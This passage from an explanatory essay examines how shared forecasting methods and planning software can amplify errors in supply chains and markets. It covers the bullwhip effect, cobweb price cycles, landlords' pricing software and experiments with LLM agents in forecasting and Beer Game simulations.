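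The defence of monoculture therefore addresses shared error better than it addresses simultaneous action. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that hiring has special protections, because jobs are limited and each person can take only one, and they leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to future work. They briefly consider cases without those protections, such as film awards shows, which could all honour the same actor. They expect competition to make the shows differ, since nobody would watch a repeat, but competition has this effect only where being different is an advantage.

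### Banks that fail together

Research on banks found a similar conflict between individual and collective safety. A bank usually makes itself safer by diversifying, or spreading its money over many kinds of asset. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that this lowers each bank's chance of failing but makes systemic crises more likely.

A made-up example with two banks and two assets shows why. In any year, each asset has a 10% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 5% chance of losing 80%, independently of the other. A bank fails if it loses more than 25% of its money. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 15% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 2.25%. If both banks split their money equally between the two assets, each can survive a 40% loss on only one of them, so its chance of failing falls to 10.75%. But the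 banks now hold the same portfolio, so they always fail together, and the chance that both fail rises from 2.25% to 10.75%.

Fewer banks fail on average when both diversify, but in this example diversification stops being worthwhile once a joint failure costs society more than three times as much as a single one. Wagner finds that when systemic crises carry extra costs, full diversification is no longer desirable, and the best amount may be very small.

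The holdings that make each bank safest may also make several banks likely to fail at once, which *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) treats as a problem for regulators. Forecasting software can create the same problem. Firms may become alike because they all want the most accurate model, just as banks become alike because the most diversified portfolio is the same for all of them.

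### Why no firm chooses to be different

A firm that gives up a more accurate shared model bears the full loss of accuracy, while the factory and the other firms get most of the benefit. Suppose one of the 100 firms drops the shared model, whose error has a standard deviation of 8, and returns to an independent method with a standard deviation of 10. Its own typical error grows by a quarter, but the error in the average falls by only 1%, from 5.69 to 5.63.

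If 50 firms switched, the error in the average would fall to about 2.9, roughly half its former size. All the firms might prefer that outcome if the factory's costs feed into the price they pay for fans. But each would do better still if the other firms switched while it kept the accurate model.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that market forces limit this problem, because a firm can profit from information its rivals lack. An employer with an independent ranking may find a good candidate whom everyone else has overlooked. Similarly, a fund can buy a share cheaply when its rivals all sell because of the same mistaken forecast, provided it can afford to wait for the price to recover. It profits only if its own forecast is right, so a less accurate model is a poor way to pursue the opportunity. A retailer usually gains less from its rivals' mistakes. If they misjudge the weather, it sells more fans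 only if they run out and their customers come to it.

Firms that want to differ from one another may find it hard if they leave the choice to an LLM. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 LLMs to give answers such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. When the aim was to give a different answer from a partner, two people matched 3.5% of the time, but two copies of the same LLM matched 27% of the time. Pairing different LLMs or making the models' output more random reduced matching but did not eliminate it. The models' explanations often correctly included the strategy of picking something obscure, yet their answers still matched far more often than people's did. However, naming a city is much simpler than deciding how much to order, and retailers' systems would at least have different sales records to work from.

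## How one supply chain amplifies a forecast error

A firm can pass on more variation to its supplier than it receives from its own customers, so a factory can face large swings in orders even if no two of its customers make the same mistakes. Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers. Babies use nappies at a steady rate and shop sales varied only moderately, but distributors' orders varied more, and the company's own orders to suppliers such as 3M varied more still. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traces such swings to four causes. The way firms update their forecasts matters most for planning systems.

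### One busy week under the order-up-to rule

Under the order-up-to rule from the opening example, a firm sets its target for stock, including goods on order, by multiplying its weekly sales forecast by the number of weeks the stock has to last. This is the lead time plus one week, because the stock has to last until next week's order arrives. Each order therefore equals the week's sales plus any change in the target.

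Suppose a retailer normally sells 100 fans a week and receives deliveries a week after ordering, so its target is two weeks of forecast sales. It forecasts sales by averaging the last five weeks, which gives a steadier forecast than in the opening example, where one hot weekend reset the forecasts. In week 2, sales rise to 110, then return to 100.

| Week | Sales | Forecast | Target stock | Order |
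|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 102 | 204 | 114 |
| 3 to 6 | 100 each week | 102 | 204 | 100 each week |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 96 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

In week 2 the forecast rises by 2 fans and the target by 4, so the retailer orders 114. In week 7 the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls back, and the retailer orders only 96, although customer demand has been normal for a month. A supplier that sees only the orders could easily mistake this for a fall in demand.

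If sales had stayed at 110, the forecast would have risen by 2 a week for five weeks. The retailer would have ordered 114 fans in each of those weeks and 110 a week from then on. Orders overshoot even when the rise in sales lasts, because a retailer that sells 110 fans a week needs 220 in stock and on order instead of 200. The supplier has to make the extra 20 only once. When the rise is temporary, the retailer later has to cut its orders to undo the increase.

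### The other three causes

Lee and colleagues name order batching as the second cause. A firm that sells steadily but orders once a month gives its supplier one large order and then nothing for weeks. Firms do this to fill a truck or to save on paperwork. Procter & Gamble estimated that each customer invoice cost it $35 to $75 to process, largely because the work was manual. Automation could reduce batching by making small, frequent orders cheap. But planning software can also cause companies to order at the same time, and Lee and colleagues describe surges that occur because many companies run their software at the start or end of the month.

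The third cause is price fluctuation, because customers stock up during a discount and then stop buying. Lee and colleagues cite estimates that 80% of transactions between grocery manufacturers and distributors were made ahead of need. The last cause is rationing and shortage gaming, as in Sterman's example of two retailers inflating their orders.

Lee and colleagues argue that all four causes arise from rational decisions. Sterman had earlier put more weight on human error, based on experiments with the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which players run the stages of a beer supply chain and tend to misjudge their stock and demand. Researchers have since given the game to AI agents too. The retailer in the table follows its rule without error, and its orders still vary more than its sales, so reliable software alone would not cure the bullwhip effect.

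### How much variation one stage adds

Each week's sales affect two orders in the table, one placed at once and one placed when that week drops out of the average. Let p be the number of weeks in the average and L the number of weeks the target covers. One extra fan sold raises the forecast by 1/p and the target by L/p, so the retailer orders 1 + L/p more fans now and L/p fewer later. With L = 2 and p = 5, these are 1.4 and 0.4, which match the 14 extra fans in week 2 and the 4 missing in week 7. If each week's sales are independent of the others, the variances of the two effects add up:

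bullwhip ratio = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The bullwhip ratio is the variance of a firm's orders divided by the variance of the demand it faces. For this retailer it is 2.12.

Chen, Drezner and colleagues prove in *The Bullwhip Effect* that the ratio is at least this large. The formula is exact if the firm keeps a fixed safety stock, or none. If the firm instead adjusts its safety stock based on its recent forecast errors, its orders vary more. Because the rule sometimes produces a negative order, Chen and colleagues assume that a firm can return surplus goods for free, but their simulations suggest that this assumption makes little difference.

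L is the lead time plus one, so the ratio of 2.12 is for a one-week lead time. The ratio rises to 2.92 with a two-week lead time and to 5 with a four-week lead time. The retailers in the opening example had a four-week lead time and used only the latest week's sales as their forecast, which gives a ratio of 61.

Only the ratio of L to p matters in the formula. A firm that must cover twice as many weeks can keep its orders equally steady by averaging twice as many weeks of sales, but it will be slower to notice a real change in demand. Amplification is lower when busy weeks tend to follow busy weeks. If nine tenths of any departure from normal sales carries over to the next week, amplification falls from 2.12 to 1.46.

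### Why sharing data and software does not remove it

Suppose the fans pass through four stages, each with a one-week lead time and a five-week average. The table compares a chain in which each stage sees only the orders it receives with one in which every stage sees the shop's sales. The ratios compare each stage's orders with those sales.

| Stage | Busy-week order, seeing only orders received | Bullwhip ratio, at least | Busy-week order, seeing shop sales | Bullwhip ratio |
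|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 114 | 2.12 | 114 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 120 | 4.49 | 118 | 3.88 |
| Distributor | 127 | 9.53 | 122 | 6.28 |
| Factory | 138 | 20.2 | 126 | 9.32 |

Without shared data, the stages' ratios multiply, so Chen and colleagues' lower bound for the factory is 2.12 to the fourth power, or about 20. The actual figure in this example is about 38, because each stage also reacts to the later dip in the orders it receives.

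With shared data, every stage makes the same forecast of 102, but each still needs more stock to cover its own lead time. The wholesaler replaces the 114 fans the retailer ordered and adds 4 to its own stock, so it orders 118. The distributor and the factory each add another 4. In the formula, L becomes the sum of the four stages' values, which is 8, and the ratio is 9.32. Petropoulos and colleagues describe growth with shared data as linear, but the squared term in this formula makes it slightly faster.

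All four firms in the second chain use the same data, forecasting method and control rule, but the factory's orders still have about three times the standard deviation of shop sales. A planning system shared by the whole chain would therefore make orders considerably steadier, but they would still vary more than demand. To reduce the variation further, the firms would have to shorten their lead times, change the control rule or use a forecast that reacts less to each week's sales.

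### Which forecasts amplify and which do not

The formula covers one forecasting method and simple patterns of demand. In *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect*, Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003) used a technique from control engineering to get a more general result. They calculated how the order-up-to rule responds when demand rises and falls in a regular wave. Any sales record is a sum of such waves, some fast and some slow, so a rule that enlarges every wave increases the variance of any record.

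Dejonckheere and colleagues found that under this rule, orders always vary more than demand when firms forecast by exponential smoothing, which averages all past sales but weights recent ones more. With a moving average, orders never vary less than demand, and they vary equally only for demand cycles that fit a whole number of times into the averaging period. They also simulated the rule on 30 real demand records from a consumer goods manufacturer. The bullwhip ratios ranged from 2.04 to 2.50 with exponential smoothing and from 1.61 to 1.95 with a comparable moving average.

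Their paper's abstract extends the result to every forecasting method, which is too broad. For example, the best forecast of independent demand is a constant, which causes no amplification. Petropoulos and colleagues add that damped-trend forecasts, which assume that any growth will gradually fade, avoid amplification for some kinds of demand.

The most accurate forecast that past sales allow can even make orders steadier than sales. *Measuring and implementing the bullwhip effect under a generalized demand process* (Marchena, 2010) gives a formula for the bullwhip ratio when a firm uses this forecast. Suppose customers who buy early then buy less, so that selling 10 more fans than average one week leads, on average, to selling 5 fewer than average the next. The forecast falls after a busy week, so the retailer orders less than it sold, and with a one-week lead time the ratio is 0.44. If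 selling 10 more than average instead leads, on average, to selling 5 more than average the next week, the ratio is 2.31.

Whether a better forecasting model steadies a supply chain's orders therefore depends partly on how customers behave. A model that correctly ignores random variation makes orders steadier. But when a busy week predicts higher sales in later weeks, an accurate model raises its forecast, and the order-up-to rule multiplies that increase when setting the order.

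### Why an accurate forecast can still be a jumpy one

Suppose a retailer sells exactly 100 fans every week. One system always forecasts 104, while another alternates between 102 and 98 and so has half the error. If the retailer has to cover five weeks of sales, the first system sets a constant stock target of 520, so the retailer holds some extra stock but orders 100 fans every week. The second system's target alternates between 510 and 490, so orders alternate between 120 and 80, which disrupts the factory every week even though the forecasts are more accurate.

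Under the order-up-to rule, each order equals the forecast for the furthest week covered, plus the error in the previous forecast of this week's sales, plus the revisions to the forecasts for the weeks in between. In week 2 of the first table, these were 102, 10 and 2, so the order was 114. Standard accuracy tests measure the error but not the revisions, which cover more weeks when the lead time is longer.

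Equally accurate methods can also differ in how much they make orders vary. Chen and colleagues compared a moving average with exponential smoothing, tuned so that both had the same error variance when demand is independent. With L = 2 and a five-week average, the bullwhip ratio is 2.12 for the moving average and 2.87 for exponential smoothing, because a single unusual week changes the smoothed forecast more.

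A more accurate forecasting method can give a worse result. In the case where half of any excess carries over to the next week, the best forecast of the next two weeks' sales has about a third less error variance than one based on the five-week average, but it gives a ratio of 2.31, against 2.09 for the average. With a four-week lead time the result reverses, and the best forecast gives 2.9 against 4.9. This is because the moving average extends a change in sales over all five weeks being forecast, whereas in the best forecast the change fades.

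More complicated forecasting models can add to the variation in orders. Chen and colleagues show that when sales have no trend, a retailer whose smoothing method allows for one will order more variably than a retailer who uses the same method without a trend, because the first must estimate one more quantity from noisy data. Machine-learning models estimate many more quantities, but usually from far more data, so the result does not show whether they make orders more or less variable.

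*On Forecast Stability* (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of stability. Forecasts have vertical stability when successive forecasts of the same week stay close together, and horizontal stability when a single set of forecasts is smooth from one week to the next. To make revisions smaller, the paper proposes blending each new forecast with the previous one for the same date. If last week's forecast for mid-July was 100 and this week's is 120, an equal blend gives 110.

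Godahewa and colleagues tested blending on four public datasets, using five forecasting methods, including a neural network and older statistical models. On some datasets the blended forecasts were steadier and more accurate than the originals, and on the others they were much steadier but slightly less accurate. The study measured forecasts rather than orders. Godahewa and colleagues also describe supply chain experiments by Pritularga and Kourentzes (2024), who argue that accuracy and stability are only weakly correlated. In those experiments, forecasts with acceptable accuracy and good stability were often more closely linked to good decisions than the most accurate forecasts were.

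Forecasts of delivery times can cause the same problem. If a system revises its expected lead time from four weeks to four and a half, it raises the target by half a week's sales, or 50 fans, even though sales have not changed. The mistaken sales forecast in the opening example added the same amount. *The impact of stochastic lead times on the bullwhip effect* (Michna, Disney and Nielsen, 2018) concludes that forecasting lead times may amplify orders as much as forecasting demand does. A planning system that revises its expected lead time after every late shipment could make a firm's orders less steady unless it averages over many deliveries.

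### What companies' records show

The bullwhip effect can be very large for individual products. Petropoulos and colleagues report a bullwhip ratio of 7.68 for a British dairy product. But researchers are more likely to publish a case study when there is a bullwhip effect to describe, so such cases cannot show how common the effect is.

*In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) examined data on whole American industries and found the effect in wholesaling, but not in retail generally or in most manufacturing industries. Seasonal demand explains much of this. Of the 75 industries, 61 amplified swings in demand when seasonal patterns were removed from the data, but only 39 did when they were included. A retailer that knows electric fans sell in July can build up stock in spring, which makes its orders steadier than its sales.

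Bray and Mendelson (2012), in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect*, used the quarterly accounts of 4,297 American public companies from 1974 to 2008, treating the cost of goods sold as demand and production as orders. Orders varied more than demand at about 65% of the companies. The variance of orders exceeded that of demand by 15.8% on average (a bullwhip ratio of about 1.16) and by 6.7% at the median company. Manufacturers averaged 19.6%, while retailers showed no amplification on average.

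These ratios are far below the fan retailer's 2.12, partly because quarterly accounts hide short swings. In the first table, the retailer's extra orders in week 2 and its reduced order in week 7 leave total orders 10 fans above normal, which exactly matches the rise in sales. If both weeks fall in the same quarter, the accounts show no amplification, even though the supplier had to handle both changes.

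*Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect Using Two-Echelon Data* compared buyers with their suppliers and found a higher figure, an average bullwhip ratio of 1.90 across 14,933 paired observations. It linked American firms through their disclosures of major customers between 1976 and 2009.

Companies also differ in what uneven orders cost them. In Bray and Mendelson's model, the lowest-cost policy amplifies swings in demand only when misjudging stock costs enough relative to running short of production capacity or leaving it idle. A planning system designed to minimise only stock costs leaves out these capacity costs, which are the reason to order smoothly.

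Bray and Mendelson's results offer some support for the view that better forecasting steadies supply chains. In their model, firms smooth out changes they can see far enough ahead, so earlier warning reduces amplification. In the data, about half of the amplification of non-seasonal changes came from those that companies learned of less than a quarter in advance. Another 30% came from changes they could foresee more than three quarters ahead, so early warning alone did not remove the problem. Average amplification also fell by a third between 1974–1994 and 1995–2008. Bray and Mendelson split the data at 1995 because economists date the start of the information age to that year, but the timing alone does not show that technology caused the fall.

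Bray and Mendelson also found out why industry figures show less amplification than company figures. When they combined companies into progressively broader industries, average amplification fell from 15.8% to 5.5%, then to 1.2%, and then to −1.7%. Surprises that affect one company largely cancel out in an industry's total, but the seasonal patterns that companies smooth do not. If similar planning systems led companies to revise their forecasts together, less amplification would cancel out and more would reach the suppliers they share.

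## When many firms act on the same forecast

Suppose fifty retailers buy fans from the same supplier. Each retailer's weekly orders average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so the supplier receives orders for 5,000 fans in an average week. The variance formula for shared errors also shows how far the total strays from 5,000:

| Correlation between retailers' orders | Standard deviation of total orders | As a share of average orders |
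|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 141 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 714 | 14% |
| 1 (identical) | 1,000 | 20% |

To cover weeks when total orders are two standard deviations above average, the supplier needs spare capacity for 283 fans if the firms' orders are independent and 1,428 if they correlate at 0.5.

Correlation can also raise the bullwhip ratio of the group far above that of any member. Suppose each retailer's ratio is 2.12, as in the example of the five-week average. If sales and orders are both independent across retailers, the ratio for all fifty together is also 2.12. Now suppose sales remain independent, but all the retailers' systems use the same weather forecast and raise or lower their stock targets together, so their orders correlate at 0.5. The group's ratio is then 54. Each retailer's own ratio is still 2.12, so a researcher who studied the retailers one at a time would miss most of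 the amplification.

### What real suppliers face

Most suppliers seem to have avoided this so far. In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Networks*, Osadchiy, Schmidt and Wu (2021) tracked which firms supplied which customers over time. Most firms' orders varied more than their sales, but the total demand reaching suppliers did not become correspondingly more variable. Some of the difference arises because fluctuations in customers' orders partly offset each other when a supplier's orders are added together. Both gaining and losing customers were associated with further smoothing beyond this effect.

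Osadchiy has suggested that suppliers could do this deliberately. He asked whether a supplier could weaken the bullwhip effect by choosing the right mix of customers instead of working with each one separately (Emory Business, 2020). For example, a fan supplier could look for a hotel chain that buys in winter. But this requires finding customers whose orders do not already move together, which becomes harder if most possible customers use similar planning systems.

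### Production planned on a price forecast

In the fan example, one retailer's order does not affect what the others forecast next. But farmers' combined planting determines the price, and they may use that price to decide what to plant next. The standard economic model of this is called the cobweb model.

Suppose the long-run price of onions is 100 cents a kilo, at which growers plant exactly what buyers want. For every cent by which growers expect the price to exceed 100, they grow 1.5 tonnes more. Buyers take only one extra tonne for every cent the price falls. If growers all expect 110, they produce 15 tonnes too much, and the price has to fall to 85 to sell the crop. In general:

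actual price − 100 = −1.5 × (average forecast − 100)

The table shows what happens after bad weather raises the price to 110 in the first season.

| Season | Price if all growers forecast last season's price | Price if half of them forecast 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 85 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 122.5 | 105.6 |
| 4 | 66.3 | 95.8 |
| 5 | 150.6 | 103.2 |

When all growers forecast last season's price, the feedback gain is −1.5, so each deviation is one and a half times as large as the previous one and in the opposite direction. When half forecast the long-run price instead, the average forecast moves half as far, so the gain is −0.75 and the swings fade. The swings grow only if more than two thirds of growers rely on last season's price.

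Random differences between growers' forecasts would not steady the price. If some growers forecast a little above last season's price and others a little below, the differences cancel and the average forecast stays the same. Some growers would have to use a method that reacts less to last season's price.

The price can also settle when all the growers make the same forecast. If they used identical software that forecast a price halfway between last season's and 100, the gain would again be −0.75. If the software always forecast 100, the price would return to 100 in a single season. In this model, a shared forecast does harm only if it reacts too strongly to recent prices.

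### Firms that change their forecasting method

When prices swing widely, a grower has good reason to forecast differently from the others. If everyone else expects a price of 110, a grower who expects 85 will plant less and avoid much of the loss. In *A Rational Route to Randomness* (1997), William Brock and Cars Hommes studied a cobweb market in which firms can switch forecasting methods. Firms can use last period's price as a free forecast or pay for one that is exactly right, and they tend to switch to whichever method has recently earned more after costs.

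When the price is steady, last period's price is almost as accurate as the paid forecast, so firms stop paying. Once enough firms have stopped, small deviations from the steady price grow. The swings eventually become large enough to make the paid forecast worth its cost, so firms return to it, and the price settles until they leave again. If firms switch quickly to whichever forecast did best, the price can keep fluctuating irregularly without an outside shock.

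A company makes a similar choice when it dismisses its own analysts because a cheap shared system has forecast just as well over a few calm years. The company can learn little from those years about how the system will perform once most of its rivals have done the same.

### When a popular forecast defeats itself

Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, is a stronger case of the reward for being different. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the original version, in which people decide separately each week whether to go to the bar, knowing only past attendance. The bar is pleasant only if attendance stays below a limit. A forecast that everyone shares cannot be right. For example, if everyone expects the bar to be empty, they all go and it is full.

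Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned this into the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose one of two sides and the less popular side wins. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), they showed that simple players who learn from experience can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies are diverse and uncorrelated.

Attendance varies more when people follow fewer distinct strategies. If 100 people each toss a coin to decide whether to go, attendance averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. If they form ten groups of ten, and each group acts on one coin toss, the standard deviation is about 16. With two groups of fifty, it is about 35. Savit and colleagues found a similar effect in 1999 in simulations of the minority game. When players had few distinct strategies to choose from, many used the same one at once, and the swings were larger than if everyone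 had chosen at random.

LLMs have not been especially good at this kind of problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 LLM agents around a simulated bar that became unpleasant when more than 60% of them were there. The agents did not fully solve the problem, and their decisions seemed to reflect a human-like preference for company as well as the crowding limit. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, LLM agents coordinated no better than people or simple baseline rules.

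### Why the direction of the feedback matters

A high forecast of the onion price leads to a low price, which is negative feedback. In a share market the feedback is usually positive, because investors who forecast a higher price buy, and their buying raises the price. Economists compare the two kinds of feedback in learning-to-forecast experiments, in which the participants' only task is to predict a price that depends on their predictions.

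Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated one such experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Six participants made a forecast in each of 50 rounds and earned more the closer they came. Apart from a small random term, their average forecast set the price by one of two rules:

positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

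negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

If all six forecasters predict 60, the price is 60 under both rules. If they all predict 70, the price is 50.5 under negative feedback, so they are badly wrong and have reason to change their forecasts. Under positive feedback the price is 69.5, so their shared mistake looks almost correct.

In the original experiment with people, prices under negative feedback usually settled within ten rounds. Under positive feedback they fluctuated widely, and in some groups they never settled. When GPT-4 made the forecasts, prices took 10 to 15 rounds to settle under negative feedback, compared with about 25 for GPT-3.5. Under positive feedback, GPT-3.5's forecasts produced large swings resembling bubbles, while prices with GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60.

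Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found that the LLMs' forecasting methods varied less than people's. Under negative feedback, the LLMs tended to forecast that the price would stay where it was. If all six participants did exactly that, a deviation would still be 61% of its original size after ten rounds, so the people who settled within ten rounds must have used another method. Both the choice of model and its settings mattered. GPT-4 failed to settle in either market when it could see the reasoning behind only its latest forecast. A vendor's default setting for all its customers could therefore affect a market as much as the model does.

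Using more varied models does not always make prices steadier. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer LLMs in a market with positive feedback, where the asset's dividends justified a price of 60. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds. In markets of six copies of one model, some advanced models kept the price near 60, while other models produced bubbles like those in experiments with people.

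When Saxena and colleagues mixed the models, the same set-up could be stable in one run and produce repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even though only a minority of the models produced them on their own. Advanced models that had forecast 60 when grouped only with copies of themselves began to follow trends when other models did. This could increase their profits but also make prices more volatile. Six copies of a steady model were safer in this market than a mixture that included trend-followers.

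### How a forecast shortage can create a real one

Positive feedback can also occur when buyers fear a shortage and order more. Suppose the fifty retailers' supplier can make up to 5,500 fans a week. If one retailer expects a shortage and orders 120 instead of 100, the supplier can easily deliver. If all fifty do the same, orders rise to 6,000 and the supplier can fill only 92% of them. The supplier could have filled their usual orders for 5,000 fans, so the retailers caused the shortage by acting on their forecast of it.

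The inflation can continue if suppliers divide what they have in proportion to orders. During the current chip shortage, Samsung said it could fill only 70% of its orders for DRAM, the main memory chip in computers and phones, according to PC Gamer's *Memory crisis and sky high DRAM prices could run past 2028*. Suppose each buyer needs 700 chips and gets 490, or 70%. A buyer that expects this to continue will order 1,000 to get 700. If every buyer does this, each still gets 490, which is now only 49% of its order, so next time each orders 1,429. When supply recovers, buyers have about twice as many chips on order as they need, and they cancel. This is shortage gaming, the fourth cause Lee and colleagues identified, and it works best for a buyer whose rivals have not foreseen the same shortage.

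Cisco, which makes computer networking equipment, had this problem in 2001. Components had been scarce the year before, and some customers had placed duplicate orders with Cisco and its rivals, intending to keep whichever arrived first. Cisco committed to buying large quantities of parts. Then the telecoms boom ended, orders fell, and that spring Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory.

Cisco's problem started with people's decisions, not with the advanced planning software the company was known for. Customers placed duplicate orders, and Cisco's managers stocked up for growth they expected to continue. The software counted the duplicate orders as real demand. Customers acted alike without a shared algorithm because they could all see that delivery times were getting longer.

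The memory industry has since been through a similar cycle. During the pandemic, buyers ordered too much and built up stocks, then stopped replacing them when their own sales fell. By the end of 2022, memory sales had dropped by almost a third, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding*.

A new shortage began in 2025 as chipmakers moved production to the specialised memory used in AI data centres. Reuters' *The AI frenzy is driving a new global supply chain crisis* (2025) reports that DRAM suppliers' stocks fell from 13–17 weeks of supply in late 2024 to 2–4 weeks in October 2025. That month, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta told the chipmaker Micron that they would take everything it could deliver, whatever the price. The chairman of Macronix, another memory company, warned in Nikkei Asia's *Rampant AI demand throws the memory chip market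 into turmoil* that some customers order from several suppliers when supply is tight, which can lead to double booking.

By January 2026, the three largest memory makers had begun asking customers to disclose their own customers and order volumes, to check that demand was genuine, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). Some overbuying may have continued. In July, companies that assemble chips into memory modules were pushing suppliers for larger allocations even though their own sales were under pressure, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026).

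The shortage has not ended, so it is too early to know how many orders buyers will cancel. In November 2026 a Japanese distributor stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, expects supply and demand to be out of balance until at least late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Much of the demand is real, because data centres need the chips.

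AI's heavy use of memory helped cause this shortage, but there is no sign that AI planning systems did. The reports describe people making the decisions. Chinese technology companies sent executives to lobby Samsung and SK Hynix for supplies, and a dealer in Beijing told Reuters that she had hoarded 20,000 chips because she expected prices to rise. Planning systems could make such surges in orders faster if many of them reacted to the same signs of shortage on the same day. But they might make surges smaller if their developers programmed them to order only what a firm needs.

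### Landlords that share pricing software

Rent-setting software is the closest observed case of rivals handing the same decision to the same system. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) examines its use in 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in the data used it. Until 2017, nearly all the buildings using such software used either RealPage's YieldStar or its competitor LRO, which RealPage then bought. Building managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of the rents that RealPage's software recommends.

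Calder-Wang and Kim compared buildings that used the software with similar buildings nearby that did not. In the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software had lower rents and fewer empty apartments. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they had higher rents and more empty apartments. The software therefore made rents respond more strongly to the market but seems to have made occupancy steadier.

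The larger changes in rent do not mean that the software was wrong. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that from 2009 to 2011, landlords without it added a markup to their costs that was about 1.5 times the most profitable one, and that from 2012 they charged too little. The software's users were closer to the most profitable rent in both periods, so they moved together because they had correctly seen the same change. The data are annual, however, and would not show a shared mistake that lasted only a few weeks.

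Calder-Wang and Kim also found signs of coordination, by which they mean rents that maximise the users' combined profit instead of each landlord's own. Users of the same product charged higher rents and had more empty apartments in neighbourhoods where more buildings used it. Higher costs in those neighbourhoods might explain this, but faster reactions to demand alone would not, because they would move rents and occupancy in the same direction.

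To tell the explanations apart, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how renters choose between buildings and calculated what landlords would charge if they competed or if they maximised their joint profit. Among landlords using the same product before the 2017 takeover, joint profit maximisation fitted the rents better than competition did, but Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between users of YieldStar and users of LRO. By 2019, the difference between joint and competitive rents was about $25 a month per apartment.

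Coordination and shared error can produce the same rents. Suppose competing landlords would charge $1,500 for an apartment, but each would earn more if they all charged $1,525. Software might recommend $1,525 because its developers designed it to maximise the landlords' combined profit, or because it underestimates how many renters would leave if the rent rose. Calder-Wang and Kim list this kind of statistical mistake among the possible explanations and say they cannot identify the cause without seeing the algorithms. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) note in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooling landlords' data can also change rents without collusion.

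An error of this kind may last a long time, because landlords who all make it earn more than they would by competing. But if the software wrongly predicts a boom in demand, its users all set rents too high, lose money on empty apartments and have to cut rents later. Shared forecast errors can also make rents too low in other years, whereas coordination mainly keeps them high.

The two problems also need different remedies. According to Calder-Wang and Kim's summary, the settlement that the US Justice Department proposed with RealPage in November 2025 requires the company to stop using competitors' non-public information when its software runs and to remove features that limit rent cuts. Those terms make coordination harder, but landlords could still set rents in thousands of buildings using the same mistaken forecast of demand.

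## Experiments with AI agents running a supply chain

Rent-setting software chooses prices, but a retailer's planning system also has to decide how much to order. Researchers have mostly used simulations to study how LLMs make that decision. The usual one is the Beer Game, the classroom exercise that Sterman used to study people.

### The Beer Game

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, each of which supplies the one before it. Every week, each player receives a delivery, ships what its customer has ordered, and decides how many cases of beer to order from its supplier. The factory orders from its own production line. In one common version, an order takes a week to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 0.50 a week, and a case that a player owes but can't ship costs 1. Only the retailer sees what customers buy,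 which is four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

Customer demand changes only once, yet the players' orders swing up and down, and the swings grow from stage to stage. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), Sterman estimated the rules players were following. He found that the swings occurred mainly because players tended to ignore or underweight beer they had ordered but not yet received.

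Suppose a wholesaler is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra. The beer takes three weeks to arrive, so a week later the wholesaler is still 12 short. A player who looks only at the stock on hand orders another 12, then 12 more the week after. By the time the first delivery arrives, the player has ordered 36 extra cases to cover a shortage of 12. The distributor sees three large orders and may conclude that people are drinking more beer.

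Better forecasting would not prevent this, because the fault is in the control rule. Sterman pointed out that a manager who ignores goods on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

### AI agents against student teams

In each week of the game, an LLM agent reads a short description of its stock, backlog and recent orders, then replies with the number of cases to order. Quan and Liu's *InvAgent* (2024) was an early system of this kind. Long and colleagues (2026), expanding on their *Harvard Business Review* article *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, compared several models with 11 student teams from Georgia Tech over 20 weeks. The students' total costs averaged 3,207. The table shows the averages for four of the models, with and without two kinds of help.

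| Model | No help | Every agent sees customer demand | Spending cap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Qwen | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

The best result, a cost of 652, is 80% below the student average and lower than the best student team's 696.

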